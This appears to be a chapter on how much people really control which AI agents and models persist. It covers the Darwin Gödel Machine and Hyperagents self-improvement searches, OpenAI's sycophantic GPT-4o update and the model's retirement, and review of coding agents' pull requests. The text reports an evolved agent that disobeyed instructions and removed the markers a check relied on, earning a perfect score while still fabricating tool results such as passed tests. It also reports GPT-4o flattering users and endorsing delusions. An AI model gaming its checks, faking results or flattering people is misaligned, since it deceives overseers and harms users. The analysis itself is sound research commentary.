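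## Automated search over agent designs: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method called population-based training. It trains many neural networks in parallel, and the training program periodically overwrites a weak network with a copy of a strong one and slightly changes the copy's training settings. In 2019 DeepMind reported on thirty agents that had learned Capture the Flag this way in a three-dimensional video game. The researchers fixed the goal, which was to win matches. Because a win comes at the end of a match and teaches an agent little about any single move, the agents also earned internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The program copied and altered the size of these rewards along with the other settings, so the search determined how much each event was worth to each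 agent. The program made each copy without human approval, and the agents came to beat strong human players.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In population-based training, a program makes the changes, mostly at random. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to coding agents, which write and repair software, but had the agents make the changes themselves. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

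Each agent consists of Python files wrapped around a language model. The search edits the files but never the model's weights. It starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The score is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used two of these in separate runs: SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that check the fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. One round goes as follows:

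1. A formula picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited copy becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and then on 50 more if it can still edit code. In the SWE-bench runs, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140.
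5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the agent.

The formula in the first step gives each agent a weight, and the program draws parents at random in proportion to the weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The first part of the formula favours agents that solve many tasks, and the second favours agents with few children. A childless agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. That advantage almost disappears once the better agent has nine working children. The retailer's script gives every copy to the week's winner, but under this formula poor agents can still become parents for as long as the run lasts.

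After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50-task sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
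| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, each working agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent had scored 14.0% on the same Polyglot sample, so the search without an archive did not improve the score. The gaps are large, but the SWE-bench figures seem to come from a single run of each version. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot search, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

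Many of the improvements were ones an engineer might have suggested. The best agents could view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

Some of these gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved around an older Claude model, solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved around OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by just over one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but the Polyglot figures hardly support that. This is a concern for an owner who rents a model, because switching suppliers can undo much of what the search selected, even if nobody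 refuses an agent.

### Why nobody approved the agents

Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), monitored the code changes, and did not deploy any agent outside the experiment. But the program evaluated the changes without human intervention, so there was no approver to apply the removal test to. People could stop the run, but otherwise they controlled it through what they set up beforehand: the starting agent, the language models, the tasks, the parent formula, the rule for keeping agents, the number of rounds, and the prompt used to request improvements.

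Self-modifying programs used to need a person at this step. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that edited its own rules of thumb. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. That user very likely would have passed the removal test, because the program drifted without him.

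A person could also have read every candidate in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about four hours and $275 per new agent. A reviewer would have had about six code changes a day to read. Nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code, and the program discarded those anyway.

It isn't clear that a reviewer would have improved the score. The most natural rule would be to refuse any agent that does worse than its parent, but the best SWE-bench agent descends from two such agents, from rounds 4 and 56. Refusing either would have ended that lineage. The search might have found another as good, although the version that always branched from the best scorer, and so also kept lower-scoring agents from having descendants, ended about ten points lower. A strict approver can change which lineages persist and leave the owner with worse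 agents.

She might have been more useful for traits that the score left out, such as the cost of running the agents. Better agents tended to cost more to run than the starting agent, but the link was loose, and some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Neither the tests nor the parent formula took running cost into account, so it was an unscreened trait like the retailer's note-keeping. One would expect costs to rise, because making several attempts per task raises both the score and the bill. Cost is among the easiest traits to notice because it appears on a bill, and an owner could quickly add it to the score.

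The other trait was honesty towards the test, which came up in a side experiment. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote a command and made up its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to fix this. The agent's code recorded a marker whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text would show that the model was imitating a tool. An automatic check looked for these markers, and the best possible score was 2.0.

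Over 150 rounds, the search found an agent that scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, even though the model was still making things up. The agent's code no longer recorded the markers that the check used to detect this. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and found that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking code.

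The winning agent disobeyed an instruction not to change the markers, so the case falls partly outside the assumption both views share. But the search would have rewarded the same edit if an obedient agent had made it while tidying up. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to "structured format instead of text markers". An approver with a one-page summary would have seen a perfect score and a sensible-sounding change in record-keeping. The researchers discovered the problem by examining how the agent had earned its score.

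### Agents that write their own instructions

People influenced which variants were created, although they did not choose among them, because they wrote the prompt that asked for improvements. It instructed the diagnosing model to propose one change at a time, to improve general coding ability, and to avoid anything specific to one project. The agents could not edit this prompt.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this influence in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can see all earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining.

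Zhang and colleagues tried this on coding and on three tasks where skill at the task doesn't help an agent rewrite itself: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on the first two of these jobs depended heavily on its prompt. With its original coding prompt, it had a median test score of 0.0 on both. After people rewrote the prompt for each job, it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372 without anyone rewriting the prompt. The differences between these last two sets of scores aren't statistically significant, which suggests that hyperagents did without the human prompt-writers at no measurable loss. The rise from zero overstates the improvement for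 all of these systems, because the starting agent failed at paper review only because it answered in a format that the checker couldn't read.

On coding tasks, which the original prompt already suited, hyperagents did about as well as their predecessor. The share of the full Polyglot benchmark they solved rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested what the agents had passed on to their descendants. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards 50 rounds on olympiad grading, which was new to them. The meta agent stayed fixed during these rounds, so the gain measures how good it already was at producing better task agents. The median gain was 0.630 with both evolved agents, 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, 0.100 with only the evolved task agent, and zero with neither. So nearly all of the transferred benefit came from the meta agent's skill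 at producing better task agents. The earlier runs had not scored that skill directly, but it spread because agents that had it left descendants that scored well.

This is the transmission term in Price's equation, which was zero for the retailer's blind edits. A meta agent edits with a purpose and a memory of what worked, so its copies can differ from their originals in the same direction round after round. Selecting by score still filters the results, but it has the least effect on changes that barely affect the score.

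One run on paper review scored agents by how often they agreed with the conferences' real decisions. The agent from generation 55 accepted 25% of the papers and matched the real decision 63% of the time. By generation 66, the agent accepted 94% and matched the real decision 52% of the time. In its notes, the meta agent attributed the failure to wording about fairness and strong work that had made the reviewer too lenient. It then added explicit grounds for rejection, a target rejection rate of 55% to 65%, and a rule that borderline papers should normally be rejected.

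This is competent work, and it served the goal that people had set. But nobody had asked for a policy on borderline papers, and that policy would matter a great deal to a scientist whose paper was borderline. If a conference used such an agent, its organisers could truthfully say that they had chosen the standard, which was agreement with past decisions. But they would probably be surprised by the rule for borderline papers that followed from it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the system will faithfully optimise for whatever biases the benchmark contains.

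### When the newest agent picks the parents

In all these runs, people had still written the rule that uses scores to choose parents. An appendix to *Hyperagents* describes a run in which agents could edit that rule too. The run begins with random parent selection. In every later round, the newest agent uses its own version of the selection code to pick the next parent, which may change that code when it writes the new agent.

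Zhang and colleagues compared this with two fixed rules, running each five times. They measured the average test score on paper review and robot rewards. The starting agent scored 0.030.

| Who or what picks the parents | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| The newest agent's own rule | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

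As one might guess, the agents' rules had a better median than random choice and a worse one than the researchers' handcrafted formula. But the differences are not statistically significant, and the formula's interval includes both of the other medians. Five runs can't show that the agents choose parents worse than people do, or better than a random draw.

Within the first few rounds of every run, the agents replaced the random draw with a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule. It is a standard answer to a problem about a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. If he always plays the machine that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one that he has hardly tried. If he spreads his plays evenly, he wastes money on bad machines. The rule adds to each machine's average payout a bonus for being little tried, and then plays the machine with the highest total. For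 agents it reads:

total = score + c × √( ln(all children + 1) / (own children + 1) )

The number c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 0.3 and the archive's agents have had 99 children between them. A strong agent with a score of 0.9 and 24 children gets a bonus of 0.13, for a total of 1.03. A mediocre agent with a score of 0.4 and no children gets a bonus of 0.64, for a total of 1.04, so the rule picks it. After one child, its bonus falls to 0.46 and the strong agent is ahead again. The bonus of an agent that isn't picked rises slowly as the others have children, so no agent is permanently excluded.

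The agents almost certainly did not invent this rule, which has been in textbooks for years and would have appeared many times in the underlying language model's training data. Their later additions are more specific. Some versions gave bonuses for diversity, for recency or for being among the best agents so far, and several runs raised the weight on exploration when scores stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues think the added complexity kept these rules from outperforming the handcrafted one.

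When agents can edit the rule for choosing parents, the kind of selection also changes, in a way that comparing scores doesn't reveal. The agent in charge picks a parent, the parent writes a new agent, and the new agent takes charge, usually with selection code close to its parent's. A rule therefore tends to stay in charge longer the more often it picks agents that share it. If two rules are passed on unchanged, and one picks agents that share it nine times in ten while the other does so half the time, the first will be in charge five-sixths of the time in the long run, whatever effect either rule has on scores.

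Unlike the earlier designs, this experiment allows a trait to spread because it helps itself spread. Even an obedient agent could cause this by accident. For instance, a recency bonus presumably favours new agents, and the newest agent is the one whose code does the picking. Such bonuses are common in search programs, and nothing in the reported results suggests that the rules were evolving to keep themselves in charge, though that would be hard to detect in five short runs.

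### What stayed in human hands

Even here, the agents could not change most of the setup, including the tasks, the program that marks the answers, the language model and the number of rounds. Each round also had a time limit. Zhang and colleagues write that they fixed these parts for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They also kept a set of test tasks hidden from the agents, which they say prevents leaks but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it does see.

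People made one more choice after the runs had ended. For the transfer experiment, they picked from each archive the agent whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less credit for improvements many generations later. An agent with a modest score of its own could be chosen this way. This was a sort of approval step, but it happened only once, at the end of a hundred rounds, and people had delegated it to a formula.

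How often a person could check on the search depends on how long each round takes. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes roughly four hours to produce each new agent. There is less evidence for hyperagents. One agent's memory file, printed in the paper, has three time-stamped entries from around generation 66, but they span 23 minutes, which is too short to estimate a rate.

A run of 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill for language models). Testing used 51 million of them, more than making the changes did. An owner who wants to screen for more traits has to spend even more on testing.

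Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence on whether fresh variation runs out, which the model left open. They report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds in their settings, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never change. That is some comfort for a retailer worried about note length, but it would not last if people kept refreshing the tasks to restart improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest refreshing the tasks, as well as having them evolve together with the agents.

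### Breeding or an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of the current techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets the criteria of success. They stress that its open-ended exploration improves the system's own ability to write code as well as its benchmark results. Boudry answers that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring, and that no agent in the experiment reproduced on its own. He contrasts it with Tierra, a digital world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Nothing outside the programs scores them, and a program becomes common by copying itself well. Parasites and cheats appeared in Tierra even though nobody had asked for them.

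For the Darwin Gödel Machine itself, Boudry is right. Agents could be copied only through a formula that people wrote and tests that people chose. The strongest evidence against this is the agent that stopped recording the markers, but even that agent won by a score that people had defined.

His account goes too far in claiming that humans still determine which agents perform best and which the search discards. People set the rule, and the program applied it to about eighty agents. The rule carried out no human preference about running cost or code complexity, because people had not expressed one. The owners of the two flocks of Leicester sheep also got some results they had not sought, but they at least saw the rams they bred from.

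The phrase "edging closer" fits the appendix to *Hyperagents* better. There, the rule for choosing which agents reproduce is itself heritable, and it can persist because of which agents it picks. In Tierra, every trait can persist because of its effect on reproduction. People still set the scores, the length of the run and the use of the final agent, so the system as a whole remains a good distance from Tierra, though it has moved closer. Boudry's argument about benchmarks doesn't apply to the selection rule, because an agent's selection code can give the benchmark score any weight.

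His argument also depends on the benchmarks measuring what people believe they measure. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened for OpenAI in 2024, because all its tasks were supposed to be solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to the page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

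The effect of a faulty test on a search depends on the fault. If a test rejects every reasonable fix, all agents fail it, which lowers their scores but doesn't change their ranking or favour any lineage. If a test accepts only fixes that match some unstated detail, passing depends on a lucky guess, and an agent that submits the best of several attempts may guess right more often. Memorised solutions are less of a problem here because all the agents in a run used the same unchanging language model. They therefore had the same memorised solutions available, although some may have been better at retrieving them.

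The diagnosing model also saw the hidden tests of the task that a parent had failed, so a quirk in those tests could have influenced the next agent's design. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best evidence that the search selected real skill is that the SWE-bench winner scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search, against the starting agent's 14.2%. So the faults probably slowed the search somewhat but did little to change its direction.

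The benchmark's narrowness may have mattered as much as its faults. The program first tested every SWE-bench agent on 60 tasks, 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The people running the search wanted a better coding agent, but skill at repairing those two projects decided most of the early branching. The result on Polyglot shows that this turned out well, but not that anyone had reason to know it would.

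The audit partly supports both sides. People found the faults and could drop the benchmark, which counts against Müller and colleagues, because a breeder can do the same with a bad criterion and nobody can in Tierra. But this took about eighteen months, which counts against Boudry. At four hours per agent, one search running continuously would have produced more than three thousand agents in that time, all ranked partly by tests that rejected correct work. Setting the criterion gives an owner control only as far as the owner understands it, and OpenAI missed at least 82 problems even after commissioning a careful human screening.

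Later systems have mostly changed how the search picks parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and colleagues presented in late 2025, judges an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Letting agents edit their own evaluation would be a bigger step. Zhang and colleagues list it as future work, followed by letting agents edit the environment they run in and eventually the hardware. If they let agents edit their evaluation, Boudry's point that people set the benchmarks will no longer hold for the resulting systems.

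Commercial use raises a different difficulty. Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, and describe the goal as controllable adaptation from experience with little or no human input. A benchmark is fixed, so OpenAI could recheck its problems one at a time. A deployed agent often learns from how customers react to it, as the retailer's agents do, and the firm can't examine a customer's satisfaction afterwards to see whether the agent earned it.

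## GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026: release, rollback and retirement

ChatGPT also learns from how its customers react, but people at OpenAI decide which version the public gets. In the spring of 2025 its default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and had since given five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Somebody could have refused each update, so this case has an approver to apply the removal test to, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine.

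In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model flatter users. OpenAI explained this briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and much more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Few firms have described in such detail how they came to release a bad version.

### How OpenAI chose an update

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate. The candidate first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour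 (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff decide how much each signal counts.

The finished candidate then went through several checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model is.
- Conversations with expert testers, known inside the company as "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec well and judge partly by taste.
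- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with other users'. It looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the model.

So users' approval counted twice, in training and in the A/B test. An A/B test can catch many mistakes, but it is a poor check on a model that training has pushed too far towards pleasing users, because such a model will tend to do well in it.

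### Five days in April

The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The offline evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the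 model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The update had good metrics, but a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT soon praised virtually any idea users put to it, including delusions. OpenAI said the effects included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder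 (2025).

The approval step did not affect the launch, since an approver who said yes to everything would have released the same update. The people who decided had heard an objection and could have acted on it, but like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, they trusted what looked like the better evidence, in this case the measurements.

OpenAI's decision on Monday to roll back the update affected which version stayed in use, because an owner who kept every released update would have left the flattering one in place. The decision was a refusal after release, not an approval step, but it meets the same test.

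But OpenAI rejected the update only after people had used it for several days. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and an unknown but surely large number of them got advice in that time from a model the company thought unfit to give it. The company acknowledged that such behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's encouragement.

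OpenAI was also lucky that the change was big enough for the public to notice over a weekend. If the same increase in flattery had been spread over twenty updates, OpenAI probably wouldn't have rolled back the last one.

### What OpenAI changed

In the short post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

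In the longer post, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would now announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

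Two of these measures match remedies from the worked model. Reweighting user feedback changes the score, and testing for sycophancy screens for a trait that had gone unscreened. Both measures came after the trait had become obvious. The new rule about blocking launches is broader because it lets a tester's unease about a problem no one has named yet stop a release. Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers now use that power, since a firm whose engineers drop flattering candidates early would have few refusals to show. OpenAI can evidently refuse to release a model when the concern is serious enough, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

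### Why approval favours flattery

The April update may have been a one-off mistake in weighting. But if people generally rate flattering answers higher, any search that scores models by users' ratings will push towards flattery, and OpenAI's mistake was only a large step in that direction.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal conflicts, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, although the community had found the writer at fault in every case.

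Then they ran three preregistered experiments (they had fixed the analysis in advance) with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

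The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
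| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering version 6 to 9% more. They liked its replies even though those replies left them more sure of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

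The experiments probably overstate how strongly people prefer flattery in ordinary use, partly because they had no neutral condition. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They also measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, not whether they came back.

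Even a much weaker preference would matter to a firm that runs large tests. With 800 people in the live chat, the margin of error on the quality rating was about 0.2 points either way. With a hundred times as many, it would be about 0.02, so the test could detect a preference a twentieth as large as the one in the experiment. An expert tester would hardly notice a twentieth of the flattery in a few days of conversation. A firm that always released the better-rated version would still release the slightly more flattering one, and then build the next candidate on it.

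There is some evidence that GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update that caused the scandal. For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues used the November 2024 version of the model and picked posts in which it had sided with a writer whom Reddit had judged to be wrong. In a 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026), researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, found that sycophancy was a general behaviour of AI assistants, probably in part because people prefer sycophantic answers when rating responses.

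The April version of GPT-4o is a problem for Boudry's claim that a language model's propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. OpenAI released it to the public because users had liked it, and later described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Harris's warning about skill at deceiving human evaluators fits this case fairly well, although these evaluators were misled about themselves.

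However, users were partly responsible for the update's withdrawal. The people in the A/B test liked it, but a few days later so many others complained that OpenAI reversed course. Perhaps the people who rate responses are not the ones who write angry posts. Or perhaps flattery pleases people in one conversation and annoys them by the tenth, which is roughly what OpenAI meant by short-term feedback. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that people may like flattery less once they recognize it. On any of these explanations, "human approval" covers several different filters, and the one OpenAI could measure before launch was the most open to flattery.

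### Retiring GPT-4o took two attempts

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each account received the new one. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period.

The next day Altman and colleagues answered questions on Reddit, and TechRadar's *'We hear you'* described grief for GPT-4o as the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman replied that GPT-4o would come back for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was back by default for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model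 to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. Over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in *Wired*. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so the percentages are a poor guide to users in general.

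On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was retiring the model because newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could keep using it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April.

The 0.1% figure is a weaker reason for retiring GPT-4o than it looks. Free users had been unable to choose the model since August, so if OpenAI counted them, the share was bound to be small. A new default also draws people away from an old model, whether or not they prefer the new one. And 0.1% of a few hundred million daily users would still be several hundred thousand people. The figure shows that a small share of people used GPT-4o, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen it if everyone had been offered the choice.

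Users protested again and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and a petition gathered over 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Software developers could still pay to use older versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI is retiring those too. It set 23 October 2026 as the end date for the earliest version, and its page of planned shutdowns gives 14 January 2027 for the remaining two text versions. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported a similar reaction, with fans of that model calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

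OpenAI undid the April update in about a day, when the version was less than a week old and probably few people had grown fond of it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months when OpenAI first tried to retire it, and after the protests the company took another six months to do so. An owner who relies on rejecting models after release should expect each rejection to be harder the longer the model has been out.

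### Who decided

GPT-4o never copied itself. OpenAI ran every copy in ChatGPT and could switch any of them off. Users who wanted to keep the model did not own it and, like any company's customers, could only complain or cancel. Bringing the model back in response to complaints was still OpenAI's decision.

A defender of the owner-selection view would explain the whole episode by OpenAI's decisions, without any need for competition among models. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, and it chose to launch in April. It reversed that choice within days because it disliked the result. It brought GPT-4o back because it judged that its customers needed more time, then retired the model six months later over the objections of many of the same customers.

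The reply from delegation concerns what settled each decision. In April, people at OpenAI had doubts but went with the measurements, so the choice was theirs mainly in the sense that they had agreed to follow the numbers. In August, the company thought GPT-5 was better in most respects but kept GPT-4o running because people were attached to it. Training on users' ratings had presumably helped make GPT-4o so likeable. If so, a trait that helped its versions pass OpenAI's tests also kept the model running for another half a year.

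The owner-selection view better explains the rollback and the final retirement, where OpenAI acted against a model that users had rated highly or loved, while the reply better explains the launch. The August reversal partly supports both. An owner who approved every retirement would have removed GPT-4o six months earlier, so OpenAI's change of mind did affect which model people used. By the spring of 2026, it no longer affected which models remained in ChatGPT.

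Feedback from GPT-4o's admirers may have had a lasting effect on later models. OpenAI said it directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, neither is a modified copy of GPT-4o, but the company gave them a similar manner because people missed it. Users' approval preserved the traits they liked fairly well, though it did little to protect GPT-4o itself.

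Some admirers now want more than a model with a similar manner. On 7 October 2026 a long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). He complained that OpenAI had retired the model as obsolete yet considered it valuable enough to withhold permanently. If OpenAI agreed to the proposal, anyone with the hardware could run and alter copies, and the admirers would become owners. GPT-4o's survival would then no longer depend on OpenAI's approval, and the model would last as long as enough people liked talking to it.

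## Human review of coding agents as their output grows

OpenAI had months to decide whether to retire GPT-4o, while programmers who work with AI agents make much smaller decisions all day long. They allow an agent to run a command, or a colleague accepts a change it made to the firm's software. People probably check agents' work item by item more often in coding than in any other field, so coding is a good place to see how checking changes as the number of items rises. That number is rising fast. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

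A reviewer who allows a command or accepts a code change is approving a piece of work, not a copy of the agent, and the firm will be running the same agent tomorrow either way. But the removal test also works for code changes, and its result has some bearing on copying. If a firm keeps whichever coding agent gets the most changes accepted, its reviewers' decisions become part of the proxy score. If the reviewers accept everything, the agent that submits the most changes gets the highest score.

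### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

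AI use doesn't account for all of that rise. When He and colleagues compared developers who had taken up AI tools with others in the same month, they put the gain at 1.46 times. They regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and had many new code bases. That caveat applies to productivity, and it's harder to say whether reviewers elsewhere will be under less strain, since a firm with older code may have fewer changes to review but need longer to understand each one.

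Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests that received no written comment from a colleague roughly quadrupled.

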